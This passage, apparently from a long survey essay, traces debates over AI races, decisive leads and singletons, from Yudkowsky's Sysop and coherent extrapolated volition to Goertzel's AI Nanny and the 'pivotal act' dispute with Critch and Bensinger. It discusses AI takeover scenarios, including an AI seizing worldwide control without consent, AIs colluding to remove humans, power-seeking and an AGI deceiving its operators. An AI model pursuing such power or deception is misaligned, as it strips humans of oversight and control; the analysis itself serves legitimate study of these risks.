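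The model assumes a decisive lead, in that only the first AI matters and the losing teams get nothing except any pleasure they take in the winner's success. If being second were nearly as good as being first, e would be close to 0 and the teams would have little reason to cut corners. The race therefore depends partly on what the teams believe about it. The model ends when the winner's AI works, so it doesn't cover what the winner does next. Merging all the teams would remove the race but leave one project with nobody to restrain it.

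### Hanson and Yudkowsky on who would share the growth

Whether anyone can gain a decisive lead depends mostly on how short the doubling time becomes and whether it becomes short for one project alone. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on their shared blog, mostly in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for a sudden burst of self-improvement.

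Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to redesign itself would differ from earlier sources of improvement. Evolution produced brains without changing much about how evolution works, and people produced science and industry with nearly the same brains as the first farmers. Such an AI would improve its own ability to make improvements, so each gain would help it make the next. He expected it either to stall, if it was too weak to make useful changes, or to take off abruptly. He also thought that people misjudge what counts as a short time for a computer, since a fairly ordinary processor can carry out about 10^15 sequential operations in a week.

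Hanson answered by imagining a company, UberTool, that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can emerge and dominate most industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to this in real life. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He was years ahead of nearly everyone. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without dominating any industry. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

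Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart still had to buy his chips and electricity from other companies and could not improve them himself, whereas a group with molecular nanotechnology might be able to make everything it needed. He considered a race in which one group out of a hundred gets self-replicating machines a week before the others. By one calculation, some replicators could spread across the Earth in two days, so a week seems ample. But Yudkowsky pointed out that the winners would still have to design weapons or surveillance systems before they could govern anyone. He also thought self-replication would probably arrive gradually, as machines learned to make half of their own parts, then 90 percent, then 99, while other countries had similar machines and kept their nuclear missiles. He was therefore willing to believe that nanotechnology could develop without giving anyone a sudden advantage,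 which is a considerable departure from Drexler's view that a single day could be fatal.

He was less willing to believe this about minds. If uploads ran 10,000 times as fast as people, they could do a year's research in about fifty minutes, and a team with a one-day lead would be about 27 years of work ahead. The uploads could spend those years making themselves faster.

Hanson thought that the world economy might begin to grow 100 or even 1,000 times faster at some point in the next century, but he found it hardest to believe that one AI would double its abilities in about an hour, far less than the leads between teams or the time they needed to react. He distinguished an AI's architecture, or basic design, from its content, the knowledge it accumulates piece by piece. Developers who mostly improved content, and who shared standards or leaked information, would advance together. For one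 project to leave the others behind, a few people would have to discover a long series of powerful architectural ideas. Even twenty ideas that each doubled a system's power would make it only about a million times as powerful, which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough.

They also disagreed about how to regard the power to become a singleton. Yudkowsky defined a winner-take-all technology as one that gives somebody the option of becoming a singleton, which they might use kindly or not at all. Hanson warned that other people would treat a declared plan to take over the world as an act of war, even if its aims were benevolent. Yudkowsky called a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent", partly because of the race through space that Hanson had described.

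Shared growth might not keep humans safe. Yudkowsky pointed out that a group of AIs could keep pace with each other while leaving humans far behind, and could then agree to get rid of them. Hanson answered that the AIs would need property rights and similar institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would be reluctant to endanger these by robbing humans. This may be right if humans and AIs live under the same laws, but is less convincing if the AIs can create new institutions that exclude humans.

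### Gradual takeoff

By the late 2010s many researchers expected AI to transform the world without a sudden jump. Kokotajlo (2019) summarised their reasoning before disputing it. They argued that sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and that no single project is likely to produce more innovations than everyone else combined. They therefore expected AI to spread as industry did, through trade and theft, among many competitors who would form coalitions against whoever was ahead.

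People who hold this view often cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2018 defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. This is slow only compared with foom, since world output now takes more than twenty years to double. If capability grew at the same rate as output, a six-month lead would give an advantage of about 9 percent during the four-year doubling and 41 percent during the one-year doubling, neither of which is enough to conquer a nuclear power.

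Kokotajlo's article *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes the idea that a would-be ruler must out-invent the rest of the world. The leader can use everything its rivals publish while keeping its own discoveries secret, so it only has to know more than each rival individually. Its rivals also can't count on forming a united coalition against it. The second to tenth strongest states could nearly always defeat the strongest if they joined forces, but they seldom do.

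The Industrial Revolution supports both sides to some extent, because gradual growth protects countries close behind the leader much better than those far behind. Several industrial countries stayed close enough in technology to keep each other in check, as the gradual view predicts, but they also conquered much of the rest of the world, which was decades behind.

The older, simpler version of the argument has been more popular in politics. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness* (2024) by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and warns that the survival of the free world is at stake. This is essentially Drexler's case with China in place of the Soviet Union. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a forum post, objects that such reasoning rests on several unstated premises,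 the first being that an AI able to give a superpower this advantage is possible. Someone could accept that premise and still doubt that any country's lead will last long enough, or that the winner will be able to control its AI. A rival that accepted every premise might sabotage the leader's project, a possibility that others later developed into a theory of deterrence.

### Leads in late 2026

No developer has yet pulled far ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models at or near the front. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese developers and are some months behind.

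Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, went further and argued in March that open models had already matched the performance of the best closed ones. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model released in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's preview of o1. It matched or beat o1 at reasoning for a reported training cost of under 6 million dollars, though such figures usually leave out earlier experiments. DeepSeek also described its methods in public reports. This closely fits Hanson's expectation that leaked and shared information would keep competitors close together. But Grogan's claim of equality is too strong for late 2026, when open models still trail and the leading laboratories have stronger, unreleased models.

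A gap of a few months between models may also understate the gap in power. If two countries had equally good models, but one had ten times as many computers to run them on, that country would be more powerful. Grogan himself expects governments to develop classified AI whose abilities outsiders cannot measure. If they do, a lead could grow without appearing in any public comparison.

The evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is mixed. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. This is fast progress, but it does not translate directly into faster research. Even if agents could instantly do 46 percent of all a researcher's work, the remaining 54 percent would limit the speed-up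 to a factor of about 1.9. Completion rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile unless he meant something looser by "recursive self-improvement" than Yudkowsky did.

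Events so far have favoured Hanson on who shares the growth, although he expected brain emulations, not language models, to drive it. Yudkowsky's argument concerns AI that can do most of the research on its successors, so it has not yet been fully tested, though it may be soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project (November 2026), a forecasting group, judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down. If such AI cut the doubling time from a year to a month, a four-month lead would grow from a factor of about 1.3 to 16. The followers would get their own AI researchers four months later, unless the leader had found a way to stop them.

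## From a governing machine to a single preventive act

Yudkowsky expected that somebody would eventually gain a decisive lead in technology, and from the late 1990s he tried to work out what they should do with it. Over the next 25 years, he and the people who argued with him mostly proposed a smaller and smaller role for whoever gained that lead. In 2001 he expected a friendly AI to run the solar system. By 2022 the debate was about whether an AI should destroy other people's computer chips. Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop anyone from building such an AI.

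### A duty to conquer the world

In 1999 Yudkowsky was more afraid of nanotechnology than of AI. He told the Extropians list that if Zyvex, a company set up to build assemblers, succeeded, he would be "fully in favor of their immediately conquering the world" so that nobody else could do the same. Another list member complained about "control freaks" who wanted to take over the world to protect themselves from bad guys. Yudkowsky (1999) replied on 2 September, in *Re: Principle of Nonsuppression*, that this was "pretty much the idea".

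His reason was that nanotechnology would remove the usual defence against violence. When everybody can use force, people can gang up on whoever starts a fight, which he called a stable libertarian solution. But the first person to attack with nanotechnology might wipe out everybody else. If the technology spread freely, it would sooner or later reach someone willing to hold the world hostage, so he thought its first owner had a responsibility to stop the spread "by any means necessary". He wanted no other power over anyone. He would have preferred AI to come first, and thought this would make global surveillance unnecessary.

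He doubted that events would go this way. He thought full-scale nanotechnology needed better AI and software than its first owner was likely to have, so that owner would probably lack a decisive lead. He therefore feared slow progress more than fast progress. If progress was slow, the best he hoped for was that a few people would leave the planet and finish an AI "in sealed globes orbiting the ashes of Earth".

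The plan set limits on what the conqueror was supposed to do but included no means of enforcing them, and Yudkowsky gave no reason to think the company's managers would stop at prevention.

### The Sysop

Two years later, a machine took the company's place in Yudkowsky's (2001) *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length text published by the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" for AI that benefits people and does not harm them, even after it has improved itself far beyond human ability. He argued that people are right to fear powerful people, because evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse power, but that a designed mind need not have this tendency. If so, he saw no good reason for a Friendly AI not to race to superintelligence and gain as much control over matter as it could. He admitted that this conclusion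 depended strictly on the claim that power corrupts only humans.

Yudkowsky explained what the AI might do next by criticising Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. Most people in it are uploads who live in "polises", computers perhaps a few metres across, each with an enormous population. The polises are independent and at peace with one another. Yudkowsky thought Egan had not addressed why they stay at peace, and he expected trouble whether attack or defence turned out to be easier.

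Suppose every AI that reaches superintelligence founds its own polis. Most are good, and a few are evil but keep to themselves. Eventually one is an evil aggressor, and it swallows everybody in the solar system not already protected by a superintelligence. "Flip through a deck of cards long enough", Yudkowsky wrote, and the ace of spades will turn up. If attack generally beats defence, the defended polises fall too.

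If defence beats attack, the polises are safe from each other, but nobody outside can stop a polis whose rulers create trillions of conscious beings in order to torture them. Yudkowsky called such a polis a "hell polis" and considered it an even worse moral problem than war.

His solution to both problems was the Sysop (short for "system operator"), a single AI that would act as the operating system of the solar system and later of all human space. Communities could still run their own systems on top of it, but the Sysop would step in if anyone tried to create and abuse a conscious being. People could do what they liked with the matter they owned. Someone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky said this picture sounded like a child's fantasy, and meant it only to show that an all-powerful system need not be meddlesome.

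After an intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky expected the AI to take the fastest route to nanotechnology and then build the Sysop or become it. The Sysop would sweep the Earth with microscopic machines and take control of everything before asking anybody for consent. Everybody could then upload and receive a six-billionth share of the solar system, stay on Earth, or take time to think about it. Anyone who created a new citizen would have to give it a minimum amount of matter and computing power, so that people could not copy themselves into poverty. This rule would also weaken the evolutionary competition that worried Bostrom, because people who multiplied quickly would only be dividing their own share.

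Yudkowsky insisted that the Sysop was a prediction and that programmers should not build it in as a goal. A Friendly AI would work out for itself whether a Sysop was the best way to help people. His reason for expecting one would disappear if aggressors and hell polises were not real dangers, or if a Sysop would not prevent them. And if it was unsafe to trust one entity with power, a Friendly AI would realise this and leave humanity with several independent civilisations.

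This position is better than wanting a Sysop regardless of the evidence. However, Yudkowsky classed the possible objections as factual statements, including the objection that imposing any single moral rule on everyone is unacceptable. That is a moral claim, and no amount of intelligence would settle it for people who start from different values. The AI would also be judging whether it should rule, and people would have to trust its answer.

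### One aggressor in a hundred

Yudkowsky gave no numbers for his aggressor argument, but it is easy to try some. Suppose that 100 superintelligences arise, and that each independently has a 1 percent chance of being an aggressor that nobody can stop. The chance that at least one of them is an aggressor is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

A single ruler built to the same standard would have only a 1 percent chance of total failure. On these assumptions, relying on one ruler is much safer than relying on several, because an unstoppable aggressor among the several would destroy the rest.

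The result depends on attack beating defence so completely that 99 superintelligences cannot contain one aggressor. If they could contain a few, the danger would fall quickly. The result also depends on the systems being independent of one another. If all 100 were copies of one design, they might all be harmless or all be aggressors.

| World | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| One ruler | 1% |
| 100 independent AIs, if one aggressor can defeat the rest | 63% |
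| 100 independent AIs, if it takes three aggressors | 8% |
| 100 independent AIs, if it takes five aggressors | 0.3% |
| 100 copies that all succeed or fail together | 1% |

If it takes five aggressors to defeat the rest, a world of many AIs is safer than a single ruler, provided the AIs do not share flaws. If they are all copies of one design, having more of them does not make the world safer.

The same numbers give much less support to the argument about hell polises. If the 100 polises are equally large and each has a 1 percent chance of being a hell, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will be, but on average only 1 percent of the population will live in one. A single ruler with a 1 percent chance of turning the whole solar system into a hell produces the same average number of victims. The argument therefore favours a Sysop only if one carefully built AI is less likely to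 go wrong than a typical polis, which Yudkowsky presumably believed.

The risks also grow over time. With 1,000 superintelligences instead of 100, the chance of at least one aggressor is above 99.99 percent, and the great attraction of a Sysop is that it would stop new ones from appearing. But a Sysop with a 1 percent chance of going wrong in each century would have a 63 percent chance of failing within 100 centuries. So Yudkowsky needed an AI whose goals, once right, would stay right indefinitely.

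### Hibbard's democratic objection

*Creating Friendly AI* also opposed government regulation. Yudkowsky expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to make AI friendly. He thought a committee or Congress would probably demand something that sounded strict, such as an unbreakable version of Asimov's laws. He also thought no court could verify that a project had done the job properly. If a law required good design, programmers who did not understand it would write code that only looked well designed. He doubted, too, that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" works well as a social process. This objection was awkward given the Sysop he had described a few pages earlier, though he did not intend its programmers to have any power over it.

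Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought this neglect of politics was a fundamental error. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers, and that researchers with $5,000 desktop machines would not control them. Corporations would design their AIs to pursue profit, and governments would design theirs to pursue political and military power. Researchers with better intentions would sell their discoveries to these organisations or lose them, as some American cryptographers did in the 1970s when the government seized their work and forbade them to publish it.

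Hibbard argued that only a strong public movement could force such organisations to build AI that protected everybody's interests. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules, as other agencies already did for cars, household chemicals and pollution. He also complained that the Singularity Institute's guidelines used words like "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without rigorous definitions, which would let a wealthy organisation define them to suit itself. When the institute asked for an enforceable regulation, he drafted one. The debate gave him the impression that the institute's members had contempt for the democratic process, and reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

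Some of Yudkowsky's own advice supports this criticism. He wrote that a project in the middle of an intelligence explosion should call the institute's expert on Friendliness, and that the expert should tell nobody else, not even Yudkowsky, unless society had changed enough that the news wouldn't cause a panic. The public would otherwise learn about the intelligence explosion only after it was over.

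Hibbard was right about the computers, since the strongest AI now runs in data centres that cost billions of dollars and belong to large companies. This makes it easier to regulate than Yudkowsky expected. But Hibbard never really answered the objection about verification, because an agency still needs a way to tell whether an AI has the goals its builders claim. He also relied on governments to restrain AI after listing them among the organisations that would misuse it. Elections and courts might control a government well enough for this to work, but they would have to keep doing so while its AI made it much more powerful. Hibbard kept campaigning for openness, and his web page *The Reductionist Apocalypse* lists a May 2023 article that called for transparency about AI on the internet and that The New York Times and The Guardian both rejected.

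### Asking humanity what it wants

The year after Hibbard's critique, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the AI should first find out what humanity wanted it to do. It would work out what we would wish for if we were better informed, quicker thinkers and "more the people we wished we were", and if our societies had matured together for longer. It would then act where these wishes agreed.

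He explained the idea with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so handing Fred box A would do what he said but not help him, because he would have chosen B if he had known. Harder cases depend on what kind of person Fred wants to be. If he wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it, the AI should not count the killing among the things he really wants.

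To combine billions of people's wishes, the AI would consider how strongly and consistently each person held a wish, how predictable the wish was, and how hard it would be to explain to that person's present self. A firm preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 percent. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about, so a distant, wiser version of humanity could easily warn people against a mistake but not easily impose a goal that nobody alive understood. If people's wishes were too chaotic to work out, the AI was supposed to fail visibly and safely.

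Yudkowsky called this process an "initial dynamic", meaning a starting point that humanity could replace. The process might produce a superintelligence, a constitution, a way of making laws or nothing at all. He hoped for a small set of background rules, simple enough for anyone to learn, that would work like laws of nature and leave the details of life alone. These rules resemble the Sysop, but in 2004 he kept them out of the AI's starting instructions because his guess might be wrong.

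He also rejected the more libertarian idea of giving each individual what he or she would want. Once programmers had fixed the rules by which individuals affect each other, nobody could change those rules collectively, so the programmers would have to get them perfect on the first attempt. A six-month-old baby's wishes, taken literally, might not include growing into a human adult. Humanity as a whole could still decide to give individuals full control, but it could not reverse that decision.

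The proposal was partly an attempt to remove the motive for a race. Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers clever enough to build a Friendly AI and afraid of making a mistake. They and an American atheist would each object to the other writing his own values into a superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought that if each side asked what advice it would give the other, both might settle on the extrapolated wishes of the whole world. But this appeals only to people who admit they may be wrong, since a fanatic who is sure of his values has no reason to risk them. A government that does not trust the programmers also has no reason to believe they will run the process they have described.

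Before the AI acted, the programmers might review the predicted outcome themselves, or appoint a "Last Judge" to review it and answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky was unsure about this check. He pointed out that someone from 1800 would have found much about the year 2000 horrifying, including some of its moral improvements, and that a judge from the present might veto a better future for the same reason.

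Yudkowsky considered it an advantage that humanity would never hand its destiny to an "external god". But an AI that carries out people's extrapolated wishes can overrule the wishes they express. He accepted that a person who did this to a friend would be going too far, but thought that different precautions should apply to a machine that could predict people much better. He also conceded that the programmers' choices would make a huge difference even if they tried to be fair. The AI would no longer start with a plan for governing, but it would need as much power as before to keep rivals from interfering while it worked out what people would want and carried it out.

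### Machines that withdraw

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, written during his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a good superintelligence setting up a world with better rules, fading into the background and "finally folding up and vanishing when it is no longer needed". He added that he was not allowed to program this hope into the AI, because that would impose his own values on everybody.

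In the comments, Hanson replied that "even very meta loves are loves". Yudkowsky wanted an AI to respect a process that considers everyone's wishes, but this was still his own preference, and other people might fight it. Yudkowsky answered that someone who cuts a pie into three fair shares is not morally equivalent to someone who grabs the whole pie, even if both act on their own values. He was right about this, but Hanson's point about conflict still holds, because people may resist even a fair share if somebody imposes it by force.

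An AI that disappears after acting also has to leave something behind that prevents the next dangerous AI. Otherwise the risk returns with each new AI that someone builds. If it leaves rules that enforce themselves, those rules may amount to a singleton even after the AI is gone, like the moral code in Bostrom's example.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had praised *Creating Friendly AI* on its release, preferred that the AI rule only for a limited time. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) argued that nobody had any idea how to build an AI that would stay friendly while improving itself enormously. He suggested building a machine only as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, to keep order while people worked out how to build something better.

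This "AI Nanny" would be a very visible ruler, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a massive number of robots. Its goals would include abolishing disease, involuntary death and shortages of ordinary goods. It would prevent technologies that threatened its work, and avoid changing its own goals or rapidly raising its intelligence. Within 200 years, a deadline Goertzel admitted was arbitrary, it would hand control to a more intelligent AI. It would also avoid anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.

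He based the proposal on five premises:

1. Nobody can practically halt the progress of technology.
2. Technology lets people do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology and prevent disasters.
4. A Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that could safely transform the world.
5. A permanent or very long ban on new technology is undesirable.

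Goertzel conceded that the plan would "sort of" require a world government. Either one party would install the Nanny without asking everybody else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now. The Nanny would be a singleton for its 200 years. In a later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he also considered a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever. The nanny metaphor doesn't really fit this version, because a nanny leaves when the children grow up.

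The fourth premise is the weakest. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. For example, to obey the ban on unpopular actions, the Nanny would have to predict what billions of people would think if they were better informed, which is a rough version of coherent extrapolated volition. Stopping at modest intelligence might make the Nanny easier to test, but a small mistake in its goals would still matter a great deal if it controlled the world's robots.

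Goertzel was also too quick to dismiss an argument by another AI researcher, Steve Omohundro, that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. He replied that this mainly applied to AIs competing with rivals of similar strength. But Omohundro reasoned that resources help with almost any goal, and this remains true for a system without rivals. The handover to the Nanny's successor would also be difficult, because somebody would have to develop and test that successor, and the Nanny would have to permit this research while suppressing other research that looked very similar.

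### The pivotal act

In the 2010s Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI turned to the idea of an AI that would carry out one limited task and leave the rest to people. *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky helped to found, defines a pivotal act as one that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". The term originally also covered disasters, but by late 2021 researchers used it only for good events that settle the problem or greatly improve the odds.

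The entry sets a high standard so that researchers cannot call their work pivotal just because it might help a little. Neither curing cancer nor proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, qualifies, because the danger from AI would remain. Even a unified world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies is only a borderline case.

An AI that uploads 50 human researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed does qualify. The researchers would do 500,000 person-years of work in one calendar year. They would still have to solve the alignment problem, but they could do it without hurrying. Other examples are making some people much more intelligent than anyone is now, and preventing all hostile superintelligences, at least for a while.

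Arbital explains this with a deck of cards much like the one in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). The red aces are good superintelligences, the black aces are bad ones, and somebody keeps dealing until an ace appears. In the 2001 version, the only way to stop the dealing was for a good AI to take charge of everything. In Arbital's version, a joker might stop any more aces from appearing, or a card might change the aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red. An AI that plays such a card does not need a model of a good civilisation, so its designers have much less to get right.

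The hope was to find an act that an AI could perform without being dangerous itself. In *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky concluded that no such act exists. He argued that no AI able to stop every other project would be weak enough to be safe for that reason alone. His usual example of how an AI might stop them was burning all the world's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train AI. He used it to show roughly how much power was necessary and did not present it as the best plan.

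Burning every GPU once would not create a singleton, because governments would keep their armies, taxes and borders. But people could make more GPUs, and an AI that had to destroy each new batch for decades would need to watch every factory and overpower every state that protected one. Such an AI would be a singleton or very close to one. A pivotal act therefore stays a single act only if its results remove the need to repeat it, as they would if the uploaded researchers solved alignment.

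According to the forum post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), people began discussing the term around 2020, took it up widely after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021, and mostly guessed its meaning without reading the entry that defined it. Many thought it meant that one laboratory should shut down all the others.

### Critch's objections and the replies

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to this version. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he wrote that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first laboratory to build a safe AGI should use it to stop its rivals. The laboratory might do so by hacking, sending tiny robots to destroy hardware, generating mass media campaigns or making threats. These people argued that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first project left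 the others alone, one of them would eventually build an unsafe AGI.

Critch accepted both premises but denied that the first laboratory therefore had to act alone and by force. He argued that before reaching AGI, the laboratory would probably develop other surprising abilities, which it could demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not taken the danger seriously. Those outsiders could then help to regulate the technology. He even favoured developing ways to destroy dangerous hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, as long as AI companies were not the ones planning to do it.

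His main concern was that the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. A laboratory that intended to attack its rivals would need staff who were comfortable treating the rest of the world as adversaries, and they would find it hard to cooperate with outsiders or eventually with each other. Some would leave and talk about the plan. Rival companies would then fear for their property and even their physical safety, and would hurry to build AGI first. If the laboratory did build AGI, it would be under pressure to act before anybody could stop it, using an AI that might be deceiving its operators.

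This is the strongest part of Critch's case because it holds whether or not the act would work. It also fits the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams take fewer precautions when they are more hostile to one another. Keeping the plan secret might avoid provoking rivals, but Critch doubted that a growing company could do so.

In a second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggested that many institutions could bring about the same result in stages. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company built all of it, but a "pivotal process" if different states and companies designed, built and installed separate parts. Critch thought the process would cause less alarm and would not change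 the whole world at once, though he did not promise that people would manage to coordinate it.

Yudkowsky replied that the process sounded less frightening only because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He called the arrangement a "world global dictatorship" and said that he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are. His questions were fair, because the number of institutions that build a system is a poor guide to how much power its operators will have. A network that can disable any computer anywhere is powerful even if 50 governments paid for it. But it matters whether those governments can still inspect the network, vote on its use and shut it down.

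Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, wrote a longer reply in the discussion under Critch's second post. He distinguished a plan that is unlikely to cause a disaster from one that is unlikely to be followed by a disaster. When American regulators held back COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, he argued, they reduced the harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did far more harm. In the same way, a careful laboratory that refused to act might do no damage itself and still leave a careless one free to cause a disaster. He expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones already, and thought any further delay could be fatal.

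Bensinger also disliked the attempt to make pivotal acts disreputable. He argued that even people who doubt humanity will need one should want somebody to have thought carefully about it in advance. He suggested looking for less destructive acts than burning GPUs, such as running thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers, who could watch AI projects around the world and intervene only where necessary. But everyone would then have to accept permanent surveillance by people they had not chosen.

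Another commenter thought the idea of a pivotal act led people to overlook small changes that could add up, such as persuading more developers each year to take safety seriously. He put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at about 2 to 5 percent, and Bensinger gave roughly the same odds to gradual processes. The two disagreed about how suddenly AI would become dangerous and how likely disaster was if nobody did anything drastic. Gradual reform is too slow for someone who expects the first AGI to destroy the world within a few years, but there is little reason to risk an attack if many warnings are likely to come first.

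Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the first post responded more practically. One described a trade-off between technical ability and political power, in which an unlimited amount of either would make the other unnecessary. Real plans need some of both. Critch liked this framing. Another reader objected that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan" if nobody can persuade the United Nations to care. Critch's proposal depends on persuasion, but a pivotal act depends on building a safe AGI first, and in 2022 nobody knew how to do that either.

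Stopping the competition might also achieve less than its supporters hope. A 2024 post by Thomas Cederborg on the forum LessWrong, tagged *Pivotal Acts*, argues that shutting down every rival project might not gain much time, because the winner could still face internal pressure to go ahead.

### From building it first to stopping it

In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed that "we" should give up technologies such as dangerous AI. Yudkowsky rejected the idea in 2001, arguing that humanity had no "we" capable of deciding this, and that if it did, it could more easily end world hunger. He wrote that before anyone claimed they could turn the whole planet away from computing, he would like to see them abolish nuclear weapons as a test case.

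Like Drexler, he thought a ban would hand the technology to whoever ignored it. Computers would keep getting faster, until AI was within reach of hostile states, then small groups and finally a lone hacker. Delay would also make safety harder, because faster computers make it easier to build AI but not to make it friendly. He therefore wanted somebody to create Friendly AI as soon as possible after AI became feasible.

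He now takes nearly the opposite position. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large AI training runs. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, urged governments to stop the development of superintelligence by international agreement.

He probably changed his view mainly because he came to think alignment was much harder. In 2001 he predicted that making an AI friendly would take at most a tenth as much programming effort as the rest of the project, so a careful team could expect to keep up with careless ones. By 2004 he described making an AI friendly as far more difficult than building one that wiped out humanity. By 2022 he saw no safe way to use an AI even for a single preventive act. If a careful team will almost certainly lose the race, or win it and still fail, there is no point in helping it go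 faster.

Yudkowsky's fear of the next dangerous technology has changed much less. In 1999 he wanted a company to stop everyone else from getting such a technology, and in 2001 he expected an AI to do it. He now wants governments to do it. This brings him much closer to Hibbard, although Hibbard proposed regulation to shape AI development, while Yudkowsky wants to stop the most advanced part of it.

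Supporters of a ban still have to answer his old arguments that states may cheat and that cheaper computing could eventually put dangerous AI within reach of small groups. But in 2001 he did not foresee that the leading systems would need so many specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, housed in data centres that are hard to hide. A government can therefore look for today's largest AI projects without searching every building.

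## The objection that a single power could be a permanent tyranny

An authority strong enough to enforce a ban on superintelligence everywhere might also be too strong for anybody to remove. Bostrom saw this problem early, conceding in *What is a Singleton?* that a singleton puts all the eggs in one basket. A state can also turn bad, but a bad singleton ruins a whole civilisation.

He also listed ways the rest of the world limits the damage one bad government can do. A country with a ruinous economic system may lose ground to its competitors, other states may invade it, and some of its people may leave. Foreign inventions may eventually reach it, and foreign prosperity may inspire its citizens to demand reform. A singleton would face none of these pressures, because they all depend on there being other countries.

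Emigration has probably been one of the most useful checks on tyranny. About three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and another exodus in 1989 helped bring that government down. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects first that a world government would leave people nowhere to emigrate to. Its argument is meant for people who like globalisation and have no particular attachment to national sovereignty. The right to leave also helps those who stay, because a government that fears losing taxpayers has a reason to treat them well.

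### Why totalitarian states ended

The economist Bryan Caplan reached similar conclusions at about the same time. He posted parts of his argument on Econlib (2005) and published the full version as "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). By "totalitarian" he meant governments that try to remake human nature through terror on a huge scale. He cited estimates of 65 million civilian deaths in Maoist China, 25 million under the Nazis and 20 million in the Soviet Union. None of these systems stayed totalitarian for very long, and Caplan asked whether that was inevitable or just lucky.

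Caplan thought totalitarian regimes had ended mostly by luck. The Nazis fell because they lost a war, and Hitler's own generals had favoured a less aggressive policy. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their systems softened because later leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain them. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised Chinese farming, and Gorbachev began reforms that he could not contain. Caplan denied that failure had forced these changes, arguing that Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people and that the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good.

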